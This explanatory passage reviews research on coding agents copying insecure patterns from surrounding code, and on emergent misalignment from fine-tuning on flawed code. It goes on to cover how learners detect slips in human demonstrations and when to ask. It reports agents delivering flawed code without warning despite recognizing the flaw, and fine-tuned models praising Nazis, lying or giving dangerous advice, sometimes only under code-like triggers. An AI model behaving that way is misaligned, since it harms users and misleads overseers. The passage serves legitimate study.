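In the first setting, an agent built the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The 96 tasks were made from 24 applications in four programming frameworks. The project already contained up to five finished applications, which the new one didn't depend on. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and also ran the tasks without any. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every functional and security test.

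The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each agent's success rate was with neighbors than without them. The agents received no instructions about security or the existing code. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other figures and the reported averages.

| Agent | Insecure neighbors | Secure neighbors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
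| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The second setting used real programs written in C and C++, where a missing check on data size can corrupt a program's memory. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained such a flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the danger. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the program followed a safe or an unsafe pattern. An attempt succeeded if the program could be built and the old flaw didn't come back.

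The tests on these tasks included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as well as the other three agents. All five succeeded less often beside insecure code than beside secure code. Their success rates were 25 to 49 percentage points lower, with an average drop of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

The 35.4-point gap is comparable to the 7.8 points in the table's last column, because both compare insecure code with secure code. The 3.4-point loss in the first setting instead compares insecure neighbors with none. More than half of the 7.8 points came from secure neighbors helping the model. Some of the 35.4 points probably came from similar help, because the secure version of a program shows the agent the kind of check it needs. The researchers couldn't measure how much, since an agent can't fill in part of a program without the rest of it.

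The remaining difference is large. Sun and colleagues attribute it to how much the agent needs the existing code. An agent can build a new application without opening the neighboring ones, but it has to read how the rest of a large program works to complete a function there. Task selection also matters, because the researchers kept only cases with closely similar code elsewhere in the program. The 35.4 points therefore apply to tasks with an obvious precedent, and the sample of those is small, with 20 tasks from five projects.

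Flaws that didn't apply to the new application had small and inconsistent effects, even when the researchers told agents to follow the style of the neighboring code. Agents surrounded by one kind of flaw mostly reproduced that kind and didn't become careless in general. This suggests that they copied specific patterns, as they would if they treated the existing code as a demonstration of how to do a particular job.

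### What instructions changed

Programmers often tell agents to follow a project's style, and this instruction made the agents more sensitive to the existing code in both directions. When the neighboring code was insecure, GLM 5.3's loss doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. On the C and C++ tasks, the gaps grew to between 39 and 55 points.

Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code generally had the opposite effect from telling them to follow its style. When the neighboring code was insecure, the warning returned Claude Opus 5 to the success rate it had with no neighboring code, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than it had without instructions. Agents also benefited less from secure neighboring code when given the warning than when told to follow the style. They seem to have relied less on all the existing code instead of identifying the bad parts.

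A general reminder to follow good security practice raised success overall. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol safely completed every C and C++ task when working next to secure code, but only 68% next to insecure code. With either the warning or the reminder, the five agents still scored 11 to 32 points lower next to insecure code.

In the expense system, a programmer who asks for a form that matches the others may therefore get one that uses the right date format but also lacks the same check. If she asks the model to be cautious, it may be less likely to copy either the format or the omission. She would do better to tell it which parts to match, but she can do that only if she already knows the check is missing.

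### Recognizing a flaw and avoiding it

The agents may have copied the unsafe code because they didn't recognize it as unsafe. To test this, Sun and colleagues took flawed C and C++ code written by three of the agents and asked each agent, in separate copies of the conversation, whether its code contained any bugs and why it had written the code that way.

| Agent | Identified the flaw | Said it had followed similarly flawed code |
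|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

The first column counts only answers that named the specific flaw, not vague warnings. Since the two averages add up to 146.4%, the agents must have both identified the flaw and credited flawed code in at least 46% of cases.

Ignorance therefore can't explain most of the copying. But an agent that finds a flaw when asked didn't necessarily notice it while writing. The office worker could probably spot her swapped digits if asked to check the amount, even if she hadn't noticed them while typing. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents can put consistency with a project ahead of security. The answers also fit a simpler explanation, that the agent reused a pattern without examining it and found the flaw only when asked.

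The agents' unprompted messages don't show which of these accounts is right. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of the cases where it handed over flawed code, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. An agent might stay silent because it hadn't noticed the flaw, or because it had noticed and followed the project anyway. The agents' reasoning might help distinguish the two, but the researchers could read only GLM 5.3's.

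An agent may come up with its reason only when asked, like the office worker explaining her menu path. Here the experiment independently supports the explanation, because changing the similar code changed what the agents wrote.

If agents fail to examine what they copy, a review after writing should help, and Sun and colleagues recommend one. But if 50 of 100 implementations contain a flaw and a review finds 70% of the flawed ones, 15 remain flawed even if the agent repairs every flaw it finds. The study asked only about flawed code, so it doesn't show how often the same question would lead an agent to report a flaw in safe code and change something that was right. If agents notice flaws but follow the project anyway, a review that only looks for bugs may help less than clear instructions about when to depart from the existing code.

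Any flaw that remains becomes part of the project, where the next agent can copy it. Sun and colleagues warn that this copying could slowly make whole projects less secure, although they tested only a single addition to each. When agents had instructions to follow the existing style, five insecure examples in neighboring code did more harm than one. An agent that counts precedents can't tell whether five forms lack a check because of five separate decisions or because one mistake was copied four times.

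### Training on flawed code

Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples, can have much wider effects than code in a project. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open questions were misaligned in this way. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

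Control models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the requests asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The flaws alone therefore can't have caused the misalignment, which also depended on requests that made the flawed code look like something other than help.

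Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational version could still cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the researchers presented the questions as part of preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

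Developers can try to filter flawed code out of the training data, as others have filtered single steps out of computer recordings, or hope that good examples will outweigh the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested the second approach by mixing insecure code with harmless conversations. On the usual questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers told the models to write their answers inside a code template, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code.

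Training on good conversations afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's rate with the code template was 0.41%, though still about ten times its rate without the template. A developer who tests such a model only with everyday questions could easily miss the problem, and a coding model would constantly receive prompts that look like code.

These mixtures differ from a normal set of flawed demonstrations because the harmless examples were conversations. Most of the code was presumably still insecure, so a model could learn to behave one way for code and another way for everything else. The researchers built the same division into a set of recipes by making every fish recipe poisonous and all the others safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored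 on a fishing trip.

Bugs are less likely to cause broad misalignment when they are scattered through good code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes a separate experiment with GPT-4o in which Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples of the same kind of task. About 75% of the code had to be incorrect before broad misalignment appeared, compared with about 25% of health advice. A company's own code is unlikely to be 75% incorrect, though tests with code-like prompts might find effects at lower percentages.

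### Does the model infer a bad author?

According to one explanation, the model treats the flaws as evidence about the kind of person who would write them, then answers other questions as that person would. If so, it would matter whether the request asked for insecure code. Suppose a well-meaning expert leaves a vulnerability in 5% of her answers and a malicious one in 90%. The malicious expert is then 18 times as likely to give an insecure answer, and 324 times as likely to give two, if the answers are independent. But if the request asks for insecure code, both experts supply it, so the code is not evidence for either.

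The calculation leaves out beginners, who may write insecure code as often as malicious experts and are surely more common. By the same reasoning, a model should learn to answer like someone who knows little about security, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why it learns malice instead. The answers may look too skilled for a beginner, or the model may already have a strong representation of villains that is easy to activate.

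Several studies support the second possibility. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found stronger activity afterward in internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single features made up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for text related to these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but it is weaker evidence about where they came from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding such a persona representation before any harmful fine-tuning.

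A rival explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of the same model. The version without safety training and the one fine-tuned on insecure code gave a harmful answer similarly high probabilities, while the safety-trained version gave it a much lower one. In this view, the model has returned to its old behavior rather than taken on a new character.

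Erosion alone doesn't explain why educational requests made such a difference. Giordani found that training on the two kinds of request pushed the model's weights in different and sometimes opposite directions, although the code was the same. This fits the erosion account, but it also means that the effect of training depends on what the request implies about the answer, which makes the two explanations more alike. Drake and Eberstadt measured both erosion and movement toward the misaligned character in the same models. The erosion was large but also appeared without emergent misalignment, while the movement appeared only with it.

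*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving that ability, to test whether the model still shifts toward harmful characters.

The training method also affects how misaligned the model becomes, which is hard to explain if the model infers an author from the flaws alone. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they updated all the weights. They suggest that adopting a harmful character is a shortcut that makes insecure code easier to predict, and that a model can learn to write the code without it when all its weights can change. This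 could also explain why the model doesn't infer that a beginner wrote the code, since training favors whatever change reduces its errors most easily, however likely the resulting author is. The evidence comes from one family of models, and some of the results come from a single training run.

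## Which signs mark a slip, and when should the learner ask?

A coding agent that finds the same check missing from every form could ask the programmer whether she left it out on purpose. It can't ask about every line, so it must first pick out the steps that look like mistakes. People start doing this very young, and experiments with infants give some idea of how.

### "There!" and "Woops!"

In *Fourteen- through 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) showed 20 infants a series of two-step actions on objects, each of which produced an interesting result. The adult said "There!" to mark some actions as intentional and "Woops!" to mark others as accidental. The infants then copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

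The infants may have understood what the adult meant to do, or they may just have avoided actions that came with an unpleasant tone of voice. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a later set of tests for young children, includes a similar task. An adult flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button and says "There!", and a flap opens to show a fish. Children pass if they press the button and leave the top alone. A child who copied only the last action before the fish appeared would also pass.

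Meltzoff (1995) removed the spoken signs in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*. Forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, each received five unfamiliar toys. One group first saw an adult use each toy successfully, for instance by pulling a dumbbell apart or dropping beads into a cup. Another saw the adult try three times and fail, without any word or expression of failure. The children who saw only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five actions, compared with 3.8 for those who saw successes. Children who saw no demonstration completed 1.2, and those who saw the adult handle the toys in other ways completed 1.0.

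Nine of the ten children in that last group copied at least one of the adult's pointless movements, such as pushing the dumbbell's ends inward. So children of this age will copy odd actions, but they completed the failed ones instead of copying them. In a second experiment, with 60 children, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a person's hands slip off it, compared with 10% after a mechanical device with pincers made similar movements. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds see goals behind the actions of people but not objects.

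Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, offered a simpler explanation, that children can tell what to do from the toys themselves. They repeated the test with 40 children aged about 19 months and added a group that saw each toy only before and after the adult handled it behind a screen. This group completed 48% of the actions, close to the 54% completed by children who saw failed attempts. In a second experiment, an adult just held the parts of each toy close together for ten seconds. Children who saw this completed 48% of the actions, about the same as the 44% completed by those who saw three failed attempts.

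Ten children per group is too few to show that the conditions are equally effective. Holding a stick just above a button for ten seconds may also suggest an intention to press it. But the doubt is reasonable, and the basic finding seems to depend on age. Huang and colleagues report that Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated the finding in 1999 with 18-month-olds, but that 12-month-olds seldom completed a failed action.

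A software agent can benefit under either explanation. Beads and a cup suggest an action, as do an empty "amount" field and a receipt for 1,250. The adult's misses also fell in different places, first to the left of the target, then to the right, then too low or too high, so together they pointed to what he was aiming at. The office worker's saves, however, all go to last year's folder, and nothing about the folder shows that it is the wrong one.

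### Reversals and pauses

A screen recording shows people undoing things, even though it doesn't capture them saying "Woops!" The office worker opens a spreadsheet, closes it and opens another, which suggests that the first was a slip. Qin and colleagues used the same kind of sign when they weighted training data using retries.

How much a reversal reveals depends on how often people reverse steps they intended. Suppose 5% of her steps are slips and she reverses 86% of those, borrowing the detection rate reported for skill-based errors. Suppose she also reverses 4% of her intended steps, because she opens some files only to look something up. The chance that a reversed step was a slip is

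$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.86}{0.05 \times 0.86 + 0.95 \times 0.04} \approx 53\%$$

The reversal raises the probability of a slip from 5% to about half, which is a large change but still a poor basis for deleting the step. If she is new to the software and opens menus to see what they contain, she might reverse 20% of her intended steps. A reversal would then indicate a slip only 18% of the time.

How long the demonstrator keeps a spreadsheet open can help show whether she opened it by mistake. If she closes it after half a second, she probably saw the wrong title, whereas 20 seconds of scrolling suggests that she was reading. But someone who knows exactly where her colleague's hotel bill appears might need only a second to check it. Using the undo command seems a clearer sign of a mistake than closing a file, although people also use it to compare two versions of a page.

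Hesitation is weaker evidence of a slip. A person may pause because she suspects an error, because the step is hard, or because the phone rang. She may also pause at the steps where she takes the most care, such as checking a total before submitting. A learner that treats a pause and a reversal as independent signs would overstate the case for a slip, because both can have the same cause, such as exploring an unfamiliar menu.

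These signs mostly catch slips, because people notice slips more readily than planning mistakes.

### What people say while they work

If the recording includes sound, a demonstrator can label her own mistakes aloud, much as the adult did for the infants, but it is hard to match each comment to the right step. Suppose she attaches a receipt, says "oops", and goes back to correct the amount. A learner that links the word to the latest action will discard the correct attachment step and keep the wrong amount. She might also say "oh no" in reaction to the price of the hotel, when she has made no mistake.

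Silence is hard to interpret as well. People talk less when they concentrate, and they can't announce a mistake they haven't noticed. Asking demonstrators to explain each step as they go would produce more comments, but it could distract them and change how they work.

### Disagreement with other recordings

A step that appears in one recording out of ten may be a slip, or it may be meant for a rare case, like the office worker's check for double payment. To tell which, a learner can look for something else that the recordings with the step have in common. If 10 of 100 recordings include the check, and exactly those 10 involve a shared hotel, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. Ten slips scattered at random would fall on exactly those ten trips about once in 17 trillion tries.

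In a small sample, a feature shared by the odd recordings doesn't show that they were intended. If three recordings out of ten are odd, a feature randomly assigned to three recordings has a 1 in 120 chance of matching them exactly. A learner that compares several hundred such features, from the day of the week to the length of the file name, will probably find a match by chance and may then invent a rule to explain a slip.

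Agreement between recordings can also mislead. If the task leads everyone else into the same mistake, the one person who avoids it will look like the exception.

### Cleaning a log by its effects

Companies that want software robots to take over office routines often start from logs of people's clicks and keystrokes. Finding the routines in these logs is called robotic process mining. In *Robotic Process Mining* (2021), Leno, Polyvyanyy and colleagues describe a series of processing stages that includes removing actions that belong to no routine and removing redundant ones from the rest.

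A cleaning program can find many redundant actions by tracking what each action changes, without guessing what the person meant. If the office worker types 1,520 and replaces it with 1,250 before saving, the first entry has no effect on the saved form. If she copies one cell and then another without pasting in between, the first copy has no effect either. The program searches for two actions that write to the same place, with nothing in between that uses the first value. It can then delete the first action and still end up with the same form.

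The condition "nothing in between that uses the first value" is weak because a person may use the value. Suppose the demonstrator enters one project code, reads the remaining budget that appears beside it, and then enters another code with more money left. The log shows an overwritten field, as it would for a typing error. Removing the first entry reproduces this claim correctly, but it hides how she chose the project, and a robot that always enters the second code will fail when that budget runs out. Her look at her colleague's spreadsheet would also count as redundant, since it changes no data.

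The test also can't find errors she never corrects. Leaving 1,520 in place and saving to last year's folder both affect the result, so the test misses them. Cleaning a log this way shortens the routine, but the robot learns little from it about whether the result is right.

### The moment a person steps in

When a person supervises a robot, both the timing and the direction of her corrections carry information. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied this with 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Participants watched a robot arm carry blocks to holes of matching shape and color, and could grab the arm at any time. The researchers had planned some motions to end slightly off target or at the wrong hole.

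Their model first learns when people tend to step in, given the robot's path $\xi$ and the goal $g$. It then reverses the question with Bayes' rule. If all goals are equally likely at the start, a correction at time $t$ gives

$$P(g \mid t, \xi) \propto P(t \mid g, \xi)$$

Suppose the arm has just turned toward the red hole. A demonstrator who wants the block in the blue hole might have a 30% chance of grabbing the arm in the next second, compared with 5% for one who wants it in the red hole. If the demonstrator grabs the arm then, the timing alone favors blue by 6 to 1, even before she moves it.

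In the experiment, combining the timing with the position and direction of the first push identified the goal better than either did alone when the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the motion. With those corrections included, the combination did worse than position and direction alone, because the arm was often near the hole by that stage and its position already identified the goal. Timing also added nothing once people had finished a correction, because they usually let go of the arm very close to the goal.

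The same group had found earlier that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. An early correction can therefore reflect high expectations instead of a serious error. These participants were also correcting a machine. A person who reverses her own step has to notice that it differs from what she intended, and her delay in correcting it may follow a different pattern.

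### When a question is worth its cost

Signs like these usually leave the learner with a probability, such as a 30% chance that a step was a mistake. It can copy the step, delete it or ask. Let $p$ be the probability of a mistake, $C$ the cost of copying one, and $D$ the cost of deleting an intended step. If the answer is reliable, the learner should ask when the cost $q$ of the question satisfies

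$$q < \min\big(p\,C,\; (1-p)\,D\big)$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss from the better guess. With $p$ at 30%, $C$ at 20 and $D$ at 50, copying the step gives an average loss of $0.3 \times 20 = 6$ and deleting it gives $0.7 \times 50 = 35$, so a learner that doesn't ask should copy it. A reliable answer removes the expected loss from copying, so it is worth up to 6.

People also give wrong answers. Suppose the demonstrator answers correctly 90% of the time, whether or not she meant the step. If the learner deletes the step when she calls it a mistake and copies it otherwise, its expected cost is $0.1 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 35 = 4.1$, so the answer is worth only $6 - 4.1 = 1.9$. The table keeps the same costs and varies the probability.

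| Chance of a mistake | Cost of copying | Cost of deleting | Value of a reliable answer | Value of a 90% accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 47.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 6 | 35 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 71% | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| 90% | 18 | 5 | 5 | 2.7 |

Asking is most useful when copying the step and deleting it have the same expected harm, which here happens when the chance of a mistake is 71% rather than 50%. If the chance is 30%, asking is useless unless the demonstrator's answers are right at least about 85% of the time. Below that accuracy, the learner should copy the step even if the demonstrator calls it a mistake, because deleting an intended step does much more harm than copying a mistake.

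These costs are for a single claim. If the agent will file 100 similar claims, one reliable answer at 30% is worth up to 600, which would justify quite a long conversation. The learner can also make a question less disruptive by choosing when to ask it. Interrupting her in the middle of a form could cause a lapse, so it is probably better to ask soon after she submits the claim, while she still remembers what she was doing.

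The rule still depends on $p$, which the learner gets from its assumptions about people. The learner that ignored habit gave odds of 900 to 1 that the office worker wanted last year's folder. It would put the chance of a mistake at about 0.1% and the value of a question at about 0.02, so it would not ask, even though it is the learner that most needs to.

### Asking for repairs and better demonstrations

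A learner can also show what it has learned and let the person find the faults. *Recovering from Errors during Programming by Demonstration* (Chen and Weld, 2008) describes Chinle, a system that builds tools that learn procedures from demonstrations in ordinary applications. The user can watch what the tool is learning and correct the demonstrations it learns from. When a procedure is too complex to learn completely, the tool learns part of it. Showing the user what was learned doesn't require the learner to be uncertain enough to ask, but it relies on the user to recognize the error.

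LOPAL, a method from Heidersberger and colleagues, scores each moment of each demonstration, and the robot follows the best demonstration available. Where none is good, the robot asks for help by slowing down, to as little as 40% of its normal speed, and turning on a red light. The person can then push the arm onto a better path, and the robot yields and records the correction.

Eight people used the system to teach a robot to run a probe along a copper pipe. They rated it less mentally demanding than two versions that let them correct the robot but didn't signal for help. In the first round they also pushed less hard than with the more similar of those two versions, perhaps because they no longer had to slow the arm down themselves. However, the full system also generated better paths through the poorly demonstrated stretches, so the signals may not account for all of the improvement.

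In LOPAL, an electrical contact showed when the probe left the pipe, so the learner didn't have to infer which moments were bad. The office equivalent would be a form that flags every invalid entry. No such signal exists when someone picks the wrong folder or skips a check.

### Variation as a reason to ask

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the demonstrations to work out what to ask. A person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but passes a laptop at very different distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

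In their model, the probability of a movement $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently she attended to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of the last two. If it is zero, they look the same whether she didn't care or didn't attend, which is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

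The method compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the demonstrator either pursued or ignored that feature. It then names the likely gap, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations. It weights the new demonstrations heavily for the named feature and lightly for the others.

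In a test with 12 people and a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared this request with one that gave no guidance and one in which the robot first showed what it would currently do. On a scale where the worst and best available movements are 1 apart, the new demonstrations improved performance by 0.021 after the explanation, but lowered it by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. People who watched the attempt often misidentified what was wrong with it.

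The gain was small and depended on the weighting. Without the weighting, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered performance, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, their differences were no longer statistically significant. So the question may have helped mainly by telling the learner what the new demonstrations were about. The test was also favorable, because the explanation always named the right feature and participants had heard in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody had the chance to answer that they didn't care about the laptop.

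The method can miss mistakes that a person makes consistently, because it treats steady behavior as a sign that the person was pursuing something. A learner using it would ask about the folder only if the office worker's saves varied, so it wouldn't ask if she always used last year's folder.

### Can the learner trust the answer?

Asking helps only if people's second thoughts are better than their first actions. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. In their laboratory experiment, people first said which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed. Many people wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

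This supports treating at least some inconsistent choices as mistakes by the person's own standard. It doesn't show that every revision is an improvement, since people may feel they ought to resolve a conflict once it is pointed out. The experiment was also limited to explicit, general rules, unlike most of what an office worker knows about her job, and to people who could see both the rule and the choice that broke it.

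An agent can give the office worker the same advantage by pointing out the conflict when it asks. If it asks only "Did you mean to save this here?", she may glance at the familiar folder name and say yes out of the same habit that led her there. It could instead say, "This is a January claim, and you saved it with last year's. Which folder should it go in?" That wording also lets her explain if the trip took place in December.

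For the tax field, even asking whether she meant to leave it blank is not enough. She can truthfully say yes, and the blank would still be a mistake because the form's instructions require an entry. The agent would have to tell her about that requirement, which it can do only if it has read the instructions.
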